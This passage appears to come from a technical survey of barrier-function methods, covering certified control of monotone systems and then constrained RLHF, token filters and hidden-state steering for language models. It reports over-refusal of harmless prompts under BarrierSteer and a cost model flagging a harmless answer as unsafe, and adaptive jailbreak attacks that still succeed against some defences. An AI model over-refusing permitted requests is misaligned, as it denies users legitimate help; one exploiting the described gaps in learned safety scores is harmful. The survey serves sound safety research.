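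A training loss of exactly zero on these finitely many corner tests is therefore a proof, unlike a zero loss on sampled states of a general system. The method certified a power-grid model with 13,659 state variables in 787 seconds and a road network with 1,000 in 542 seconds. On a model of animal populations, an earlier solver took 47 seconds with two species and failed to finish within 12 hours with three, while the new method took 62 seconds with 2,000.

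The number of simulator queries grows only linearly with the number of state variables, provided the number of boxes doesn't also grow. To keep the number of boxes small, Alavi and colleagues relax the last condition so that B must stay low only after a run of K low values. They used K = 50,000 for the road network. With K = 1, even a network of two roads required 103,000 boxes.

These results don't carry over to most robots. All the test systems were monotone, and "unsafe" meant that some quantity was too large. If each action also has a lower limit, the lowest action is always the safest, so choosing a safe action is easy. A car that can pass an obstacle on either side doesn't have this structure. Any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but the experiments don't show how well certificates work after such an embedding. The proof is also about the simulator, so it applies to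 the real system only if the simulator is accurate.

### What the proof takes for granted

**The dynamics.** In the first wall example, suppose a slope adds 0.2 metres per second to the vehicle's speed towards the wall, and the model leaves this out. The controller still commands a speed of h, so dh/dt = −h − 0.2, and h tends to −0.2. The vehicle ends up 0.8 metres from the wall, although every calculation was correct for the model.

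**The state estimate** matters in the same way. If a sensor overestimates the distance by 0.3 metres, the vehicle stops only 0.7 metres from the wall. If a neural network estimates the distance from camera images, someone has to bound its error on every image the camera might take. The image proofs in verification competitions don't do this.

The controller must also have enough **control authority**. The formula for the braking car assumed that the brakes could slow it by 8 metres per second squared. If a wet road halves this, the car needs 50 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, but h still classifies 26 metres from the wall as safe. When the car gets there, the quadratic programme has a solution, which is full braking, but the car still hits the wall.

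**The function h** must be negative in every state that people want to avoid. In the cart-and-pole test by Vertovec and colleagues, the only forbidden states are those with the cart more than 2 metres from the centre. Nothing requires h to be negative where the pole tilts by 30 degrees, the edge of the checked region. The pole could therefore tilt further, into states that the proof doesn't cover. In Wang's pendulum test, a band of forbidden speeds along the edge of the checked region prevents such an escape.

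### Allowing for errors

Robust versions replace exact knowledge with a bound on the error. If the true ds/dt differs from the model's by at most ε, it is enough that the model's prediction satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −αh + ‖∇h‖ε.

For the vehicle on the slope, ε is 0.2, so it may approach at no more than h − 0.2. It then stays at least 1 metre from the wall even if the slope pushes as hard as possible. On level ground, it stops at 1.2 metres, so it loses 20 centimetres of usable space under the robust rule. The rule also requires the vehicle to be able to reverse at 0.2 metres per second. Without a reverse gear, no safe set would exist, because the slope would eventually push the vehicle into the wall.

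A sensor with an error of up to 0.3 metres requires a similar margin. If the controller subtracts 0.3 from every reading, the vehicle stops between 1 and 1.6 metres from the wall, depending on the actual error.

Wei and colleagues use such an error bound in both training and verification, and let it vary with the state. Their controller provably brings the system close to the target and keeps it there, but persistent disturbances may keep it from settling exactly on the target. They stress that the guarantee is only as strong as the error bound. If the bound comes from data and holds with 99% confidence, the safety conclusion also holds with 99% confidence.

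Probabilistic versions can also allow for disturbances with no maximum size, such as normally distributed gusts. A strong enough gust can push almost any system out of its safe set, and the small risks at each step add up, so the guarantee usually has to be a probability of staying safe over a limited time.

Another option is to make the verification probabilistic. Wang suggests fitting a statistical model to the values of the condition at sampled states, then testing where the model's predictions are most uncertain. This could handle more state variables than branch-and-bound, but it would give only a degree of confidence that h has no violations, and that confidence would depend on how well the model describes h between the samples.

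## What do barriers achieve for language models?

Nobody has a formula for harmful text, so developers train a second network to score how harmful a text is and limit that score. Barrier methods can keep average scores within limits during training, and when applied as a model writes, they can make it much harder to misuse. One method has a proof that covers every version of the model tried during training, but its only test on a language model adjusted just eight weights. Most of the proofs concern the score, so they don't cover harm that the scoring network misses.

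### Fine-tuning with a limit on harm

A language model is a policy: given a prompt and the text so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. Developers first train it to predict text and to imitate good answers. They then often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and a reward model learns a score r from their choices. In the usual Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

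1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))),

so an answer that scores one point higher should win 73% of comparisons. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model's weights to raise the average score.

A single score mixes helpfulness with harmlessness. *Safe RLHF* (2023) separates them by training a reward model r for helpfulness and a cost model c for harm. In the form given by *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), the problem is to

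maximise E[r(z, y)] − β · KL subject to E[c(z, y)] ≤ d,

where z is a prompt, y is the model's answer, and the KL term penalises drifting away from the original model.

Comparisons alone can't support such a limit, because adding 5 to every score would leave all the comparisons unchanged. The cost model therefore also learns from labels that mark each answer as safe or unsafe, with zero as the dividing line. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) counts a single answer as safe only if its cost is at most zero. Requiring only the average cost to be at most zero (d = 0) is much weaker. If nine answers in ten have a cost of −1 and the tenth has a cost of 9, the average is zero, so the model meets the limit even though one answer in ten is unsafe.

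Replacing each cost with max(0, c) before averaging would stop safe answers from offsetting harmful ones. But the average could then never be negative, so with a limit of zero, a log barrier would have no slack to start from.

### Why primal-dual fine-tuning oscillates

*Safe RLHF* uses a primal-dual method, with a moving average of the cost to estimate the violation.

The updates to the weights and to the multiplier can keep overshooting each other. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) illustrates this with a simple problem of the same kind, in which one player chooses u to maximise a · u · v and the other chooses v to minimise it. The solution is u = v = 0. With a step size of α, each simultaneous gradient step multiplies the distance from the solution by √(1 + α²a²). If αa is 0.1, the players are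 64% further from the solution after 100 steps. Standard theorems cover the average of all the iterates rather than the last model, which is the one developers deploy.

The paper's second example has a single prompt and two possible answers. The risky answer has a reward of 1 and the other has a reward of 0, and the model may give the risky answer at most 30% of the time. The original model already gives it 30% of the time, and the correct multiplier is 1. With β = 0.05, the optimal model gives the risky answer 76% of the time if the multiplier is 0.9, but only 5% of the time if it is 1.1. A small error in the multiplier therefore changes the model's behaviour drastically. In the paper's simulation, the standard method never settled.

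Li and colleagues use an "optimistic" update, which replaces the multiplier's current gradient, gₜ, with a prediction of the next one, 2gₜ − gₜ₋₁. When the violation falls from 0.3 to 0.2, for example, the multiplier changes as if the violation were already 0.1, which damps the oscillation.

They prove that the last policy converges to the best feasible one if the optimiser can choose any policy and the calculations are exact. When the optimiser can only adjust a network's weights, they prove convergence only to a neighbourhood of the optimum. The neighbourhood's size depends on the errors in each update and on the smallest probability the model gives to any answer.

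Li and colleagues also fine-tuned Alpaca-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, applying the correction only to the multiplier. The optimistic version met the safety limit, while the standard version ended with worse safety scores. They deliberately chose step sizes large enough to make the standard version unstable, so the result shows that the optimistic version tolerates bad settings, not that it beats a well-tuned standard version. The evaluation also used the same kind of learned scores as the training.

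### A log barrier in fine-tuning

Dhillon and colleagues tested a log barrier by fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on 340,000 example conversations, with minimum average scores for helpfulness and harmlessness as constraints. The loss was the average negative log-probability per token of the example answers. They call this perplexity, although most papers use that word for its exponential.

L3M, the method of Dhillon and colleagues, uses the relaxed barrier of Kervadec and colleagues, with μ falling from 1 to 10⁻⁶ during training. It takes only one gradient step at each value of μ, and Dhillon and colleagues acknowledge that convergence is not guaranteed in this setting.

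The barrier's force depends on the slack, and a batch of 64 conversations gives only a noisy estimate of it. L3M divides by a moving average of the slack over recent batches, which is less noisy but lags behind the current weights. At each step, L3M flips a coin to choose between reducing the loss and enforcing the constraints, and it shortens any gradient longer than 1. This clipping keeps training stable, but it also stops the barrier's force from growing without limit near the boundary.

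The L3M models met their average limits on test prompts. For three pairs of limits, Dhillon and colleagues also report the loss of a primal-dual method:

| Minimum helpfulness | Minimum harmlessness | Loss with log barrier | Loss with primal-dual method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.818 | 0.822 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.814 | 0.822 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.820 | 0.825 |

Across all seven pairs of limits, L3M's loss ranged from 0.804 to 0.820, compared with 0.805 for a model trained without limits. The primal-dual models also met the limits, but they went further than the limits required and had a higher loss.

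These differences are tiny. The largest, 0.008, means that the model gives the correct token a typical probability of 44.3% instead of 44.0%. Each loss also has a reported standard deviation of 0.3. If this is the spread across the roughly 1,700 test conversations, the standard error of each mean is about 0.007, nearly as large as the largest difference. Comparing the methods conversation by conversation might be more precise, but the paper doesn't report this. Dhillon and colleagues found the primal-dual method extremely sensitive to the multiplier's learning rate, so better tuning might also eliminate the differences. The experiment shows that a log barrier can work at this scale, but not that it clearly beats the primal-dual method.

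They also trained ten models to keep the average length of their answers within a given range. All ten succeeded on test prompts, even when the range was only 12.5 tokens wide. One model had to average between 75 and 87.5 tokens, for example, and averaged 82.9. The loss stayed between 0.804 and 0.811.

Individual answers can still fall far outside the range. When asked for the four main types of macromolecules in living organisms, a model trained to give short answers replied with a list of eight words, well below 50 tokens, the lowest limit in any of the ten ranges. Such exceptions are harmless when the constraint is on length, but a limit on average harm allows them too.

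### Keeping every version of the model within the limit

During RLHF, people may see answers from many intermediate versions of a model, so a violation can matter even if the final version is safe. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adapt LB-SGD to this setting. Their method doesn't need a reward model or a cost model, because it estimates everything from people's judgments. Each update has three steps:

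1. The current model answers a set of prompts, and evaluators judge whether each answer is acceptable. If 70% of them approve an answer, the Bradley–Terry formula gives it a slack of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The average over all answers estimates the model's slack.
2. The method shifts the weights a short distance in a random direction and generates a second answer to the same prompt. Evaluators choose the more helpful and the less harmful answer of each pair. Averaging over many pairs, each with its own direction, gives the gradients.
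3. The method takes a step on the log barrier objective, using a lower confidence bound for the slack. As in LB-SGD, the step can use up at most half of that slack.

Both answers in a pair use the same random numbers, so they are identical until the two versions produce different tokens. This removes much of the noise from the comparison.

According to the theorem, with high probability, every version of the model keeps a slack of at least cμ and every shifted version keeps at least half that, whereas Ni and Kamgarpour's theorem for LB-SGD covers only the main sequence of policies. Again, c shrinks exponentially with the number of constraints, from at most 0.083 for one constraint to about 0.00001 for three. The proof relies on the same main assumptions as LB-SGD's, plus evaluators who follow a known formula, and it again covers only an average limit.

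The number of judgments needed for an error of ε grows as ε⁻⁸ + d⁵ε⁻⁷ for d weights. Chen and colleagues emphasise that the leading term, ε⁻⁸, doesn't depend on d, but it exceeds the second term only when ε is below 1/d⁵, which is 1/32,768 for eight weights. At ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, eight weights require about 3 × 10¹¹ judgments and a million weights require about 10³⁷.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with about 3 billion weights. They froze all the weights and trained a small add-on with eight adjustable numbers. For each question, they simulated 256 evaluators using the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF, which came to about 157 million simulated judgments per run over 300 updates. They ran the log barrier and primal-dual methods with three random seeds each, and the unconstrained method with one. The table shows the results. Helpfulness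 started at 2.39.

| Method | Versions over the limit | Lowest slack | Final helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log barrier | 0% | 0.025 | 2.74 |
| Primal-dual | 43.5% | −0.512 | 2.94 |
| Helpfulness only | 91.7% | −1.029 | 3.52 |

The barrier clearly made training safer but reduced helpfulness somewhat. Part of the primal-dual method's lead came from versions that exceeded the limit, but its versions within it still averaged 2.86.

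The test doesn't confirm the theorem, though. The code estimated its confidence margins from the data and used five times the largest measured curvature as the smoothness constant. Measurements of the slack had a standard error of about 0.05, so the version with a slack of 0.025 may have been over the limit. For the shifted versions, Chen and colleagues measured only the average slack at each update.

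### A fixed penalty instead of a barrier

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replace the multiplier with a fixed penalty. If R(x) is the average helpfulness of a model with weights x and C(x) is its average harm score, they maximise

R(x) − λ · max(0, C(x) − d).

If helpfulness scores lie between 0 and some maximum R_max, the best model exceeds the limit by at most R_max/λ. The argument is the same as for the relaxed barrier and again applies only to the global optimum. Pandit and colleagues claim guaranteed feasibility in their abstract, but their theorem allows a small violation of an average limit. In practice, they choose a moderate λ by experiment, without using R_max.

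Their criticism of the cost model in Safe RLHF is more persuasive. That model is trained on comparisons as well as labels, and k answers to a prompt give k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k labels. Even when both answers are harmless, a comparison pushes up the cost of one, possibly past zero. In one example, a user asks how a character in a book could pick a lock, and the answer suggests calling a locksmith. The old cost model rated this answer unsafe, with a score of 0.80. The new one, trained only on 2,500 labelled answers, gave it 0.05.

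People compared the resulting language model with the Safe RLHF model on 1,172 prompts. They judged the new model less harmful on 677 prompts and more harmful on 455, and more helpful on 602 and less helpful on 503. Pandit and colleagues changed both the penalty and the cost model, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the penalty contributed.

On 120 new jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into giving harmful answers, the new language model gave 14 unsafe answers and Safe RLHF's gave 98. However, these counts come from the new cost model, which the new language model had been trained to satisfy.

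### Filtering words as the model writes

Control barrier functions act on each answer as the model writes it, without changing the weights. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) describes filters that remove candidate words that would take the text past a toxicity threshold. CBF-LLM is an early example. The state is the text so far, and h is a classifier's safety score for it. The discrete version of the control barrier condition lets h fall by at most a fixed share with each word. If h is 0.4 and the share is 50%, the filter removes every word that would take h below 0.2.

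The dynamics are known exactly here, because the next state is the current text plus one word. The filter can always end the answer, though perhaps in mid-sentence, so it avoids the problem of the car that can't stop in time. So if the score starts above zero, it stays above zero for every partial answer. But a classifier has to score many candidate words at every step.

### Steering the model's hidden states

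*Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, BarrierSteer, that works inside the network instead of scoring candidate words. It uses the hidden state at layer 20, which is the list of numbers that layer computes for the current token. Small networks learn to give positive values to hidden states from safe answers and negative values to those from unsafe ones. The labels apply to whole answers, so every token of an unsafe answer counts as unsafe, even those in a harmless opening.

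If there are several barriers b₁, …, b_K, for instance for violence and privacy, BarrierSteer combines them into

B = −(1/κ) log(e^(−κb₁) + … + e^(−κb_K)).

B is never larger than the smallest bₖ, so if B is positive, all the barriers are positive. When the next hidden state would violate the barrier condition, a formula replaces it with the nearest state that satisfies a linear approximation of the condition. This takes 2.4 milliseconds per corrected token, compared with 191 milliseconds for the closest earlier method.

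The proof assumes that the controller can change the hidden state in any direction, and that the difference between two successive states describes its motion well enough for one step. A real transformer computes each hidden state anew from the whole text, so the proof holds only locally and doesn't cover a complete answer. The guarantee is also weak if the state is already unsafe. At the default strength of α = 0.01, the condition requires the violation to shrink by only about 1% per token, which leaves 37% of it after 100 tokens. The results are much better, presumably because a small push early in an answer is often enough to make the model refuse.

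Each cell in the table gives the percentage without BarrierSteer, then with it. The second column is the average success rate of nine kinds of attack. The training data came from the same nine kinds, but the test used different harmful requests. Tran and colleagues used the adaptive attack only for testing. It searches for prompts that defeat the defended model.

| Model | Success of nine known attacks | Success of adaptive attack | Harmless prompts refused | Maths problems solved |
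|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9b | 19.5 → 0.0 | 70 → 53 | 28.0 → 32.0 | 74.2 → 73.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 → 0.8 | 74 → 20 | 20.4 → 21.0 | 64.2 → 62.6 |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1 → 1.3 | 72 → 2 | 41.6 → 43.4 | 20.9 → 20.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 → 0.7 | 62 → 25 | 27.6 → 29.4 | 24.9 → 13.0 |

BarrierSteer stopped almost all of the known attacks, but the adaptive attack still succeeded more than half the time on Gemma. Its success rate varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points.

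Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than two points on every model. Maths performance roughly halved on Qwen, although Tran and colleagues say that it held up. Making the steering ten times weaker didn't help, and three other steering methods caused a similar drop, so the cause may be the way these methods intervene in this small model. Making the steering 100 times stronger reduced the adaptive attack's success rate on Qwen to 3%, but the model refused 77% of harmless prompts.

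### A margin from the boundary

An ordinary control barrier function allows the state to come arbitrarily close to the boundary, where a small error can push it across. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, therefore add a barrier Lyapunov function,

V(h) = log(h / (h − ε)) for h > ε,

which tends to infinity as h falls to a chosen margin ε. The controller has to reduce V whenever h is below a target level. The proof then shows that h never falls below its starting value or the target level, whichever is lower.

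The state is the internal representations of all the tokens, and time is measured in layers of the network rather than words. The controller changes the first token's representation, while the classifier reads the last token's. Because the first token can affect the last only through attention, the controller can't set how fast h changes, only how fast that rate changes, much as a driver controls a car's position through its acceleration.

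*Deep learning from a control vantage point* reports that, for this kind of control, a toxicity classifier gives a valid control barrier function for almost every choice of the model's weights. Singh and colleagues caution that "almost every" applies to one state at a time, so someone still has to check each particular model over the whole region where it will operate. Their proof holds only inside such a region and assumes a smooth classifier, a continuously acting controller and no limit on how far the controller can change the first token. They state that the guarantee covers this idealised model and its score, not the behaviour of a deployed language model.

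Singh and colleagues simulated a transformer with two tokens, each a point on a circle, and defined toxicity as distance from a chosen "safe" direction. The simulation didn't generate any text, so there are no attack-success rates. Over 150 trials with ε = 0.1, the median closest approach to the boundary was 0.34, compared with 0.08 for an ordinary control barrier function. In 1.3% of the trials, h fell below the margin, which the theorem rules out for continuous control. They suspect that the discrete time steps were responsible.

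### Explicit limits and learned scores

Dhillon and colleagues, like Kliachkin and colleagues, prefer explicit limits to hand-tuned weights, and their length experiments support this preference. A developer can ask for 75 to 100 tokens and get an average length in that range, whereas nobody knows in advance which weight on length would have the same effect.

The advantage is smaller for learned scores. A minimum harmlessness of 4 is hard to interpret until someone has read answers that score 4, and a different reward model would need a different number. Explicit limits also don't require a barrier, since Safe RLHF and the fixed-penalty method use them too. The best reason to choose a barrier is to keep the model within the limit throughout training, as in the experiment by Chen and colleagues.

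Even with these methods, a proof about an answer's safety score does not prove that the answer is harmless. In Pandit and colleagues' study, human experts judged 56 of 898 answers unsafe after the cost model had passed them as safe. So even if every answer were guaranteed to pass this cost model, about one in 16 would have been unsafe. The share could be higher after further training against the cost model, or under attack. Tran and colleagues accordingly say that their guarantee holds only if the learned barriers capture the intended safety property.

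Chen and colleagues propose using people's judgments directly, which would avoid the learned score, although evaluators make mistakes too. But even for eight weights, the experiment needed so many judgments that Chen and colleagues had to simulate the evaluators with a learned cost model.
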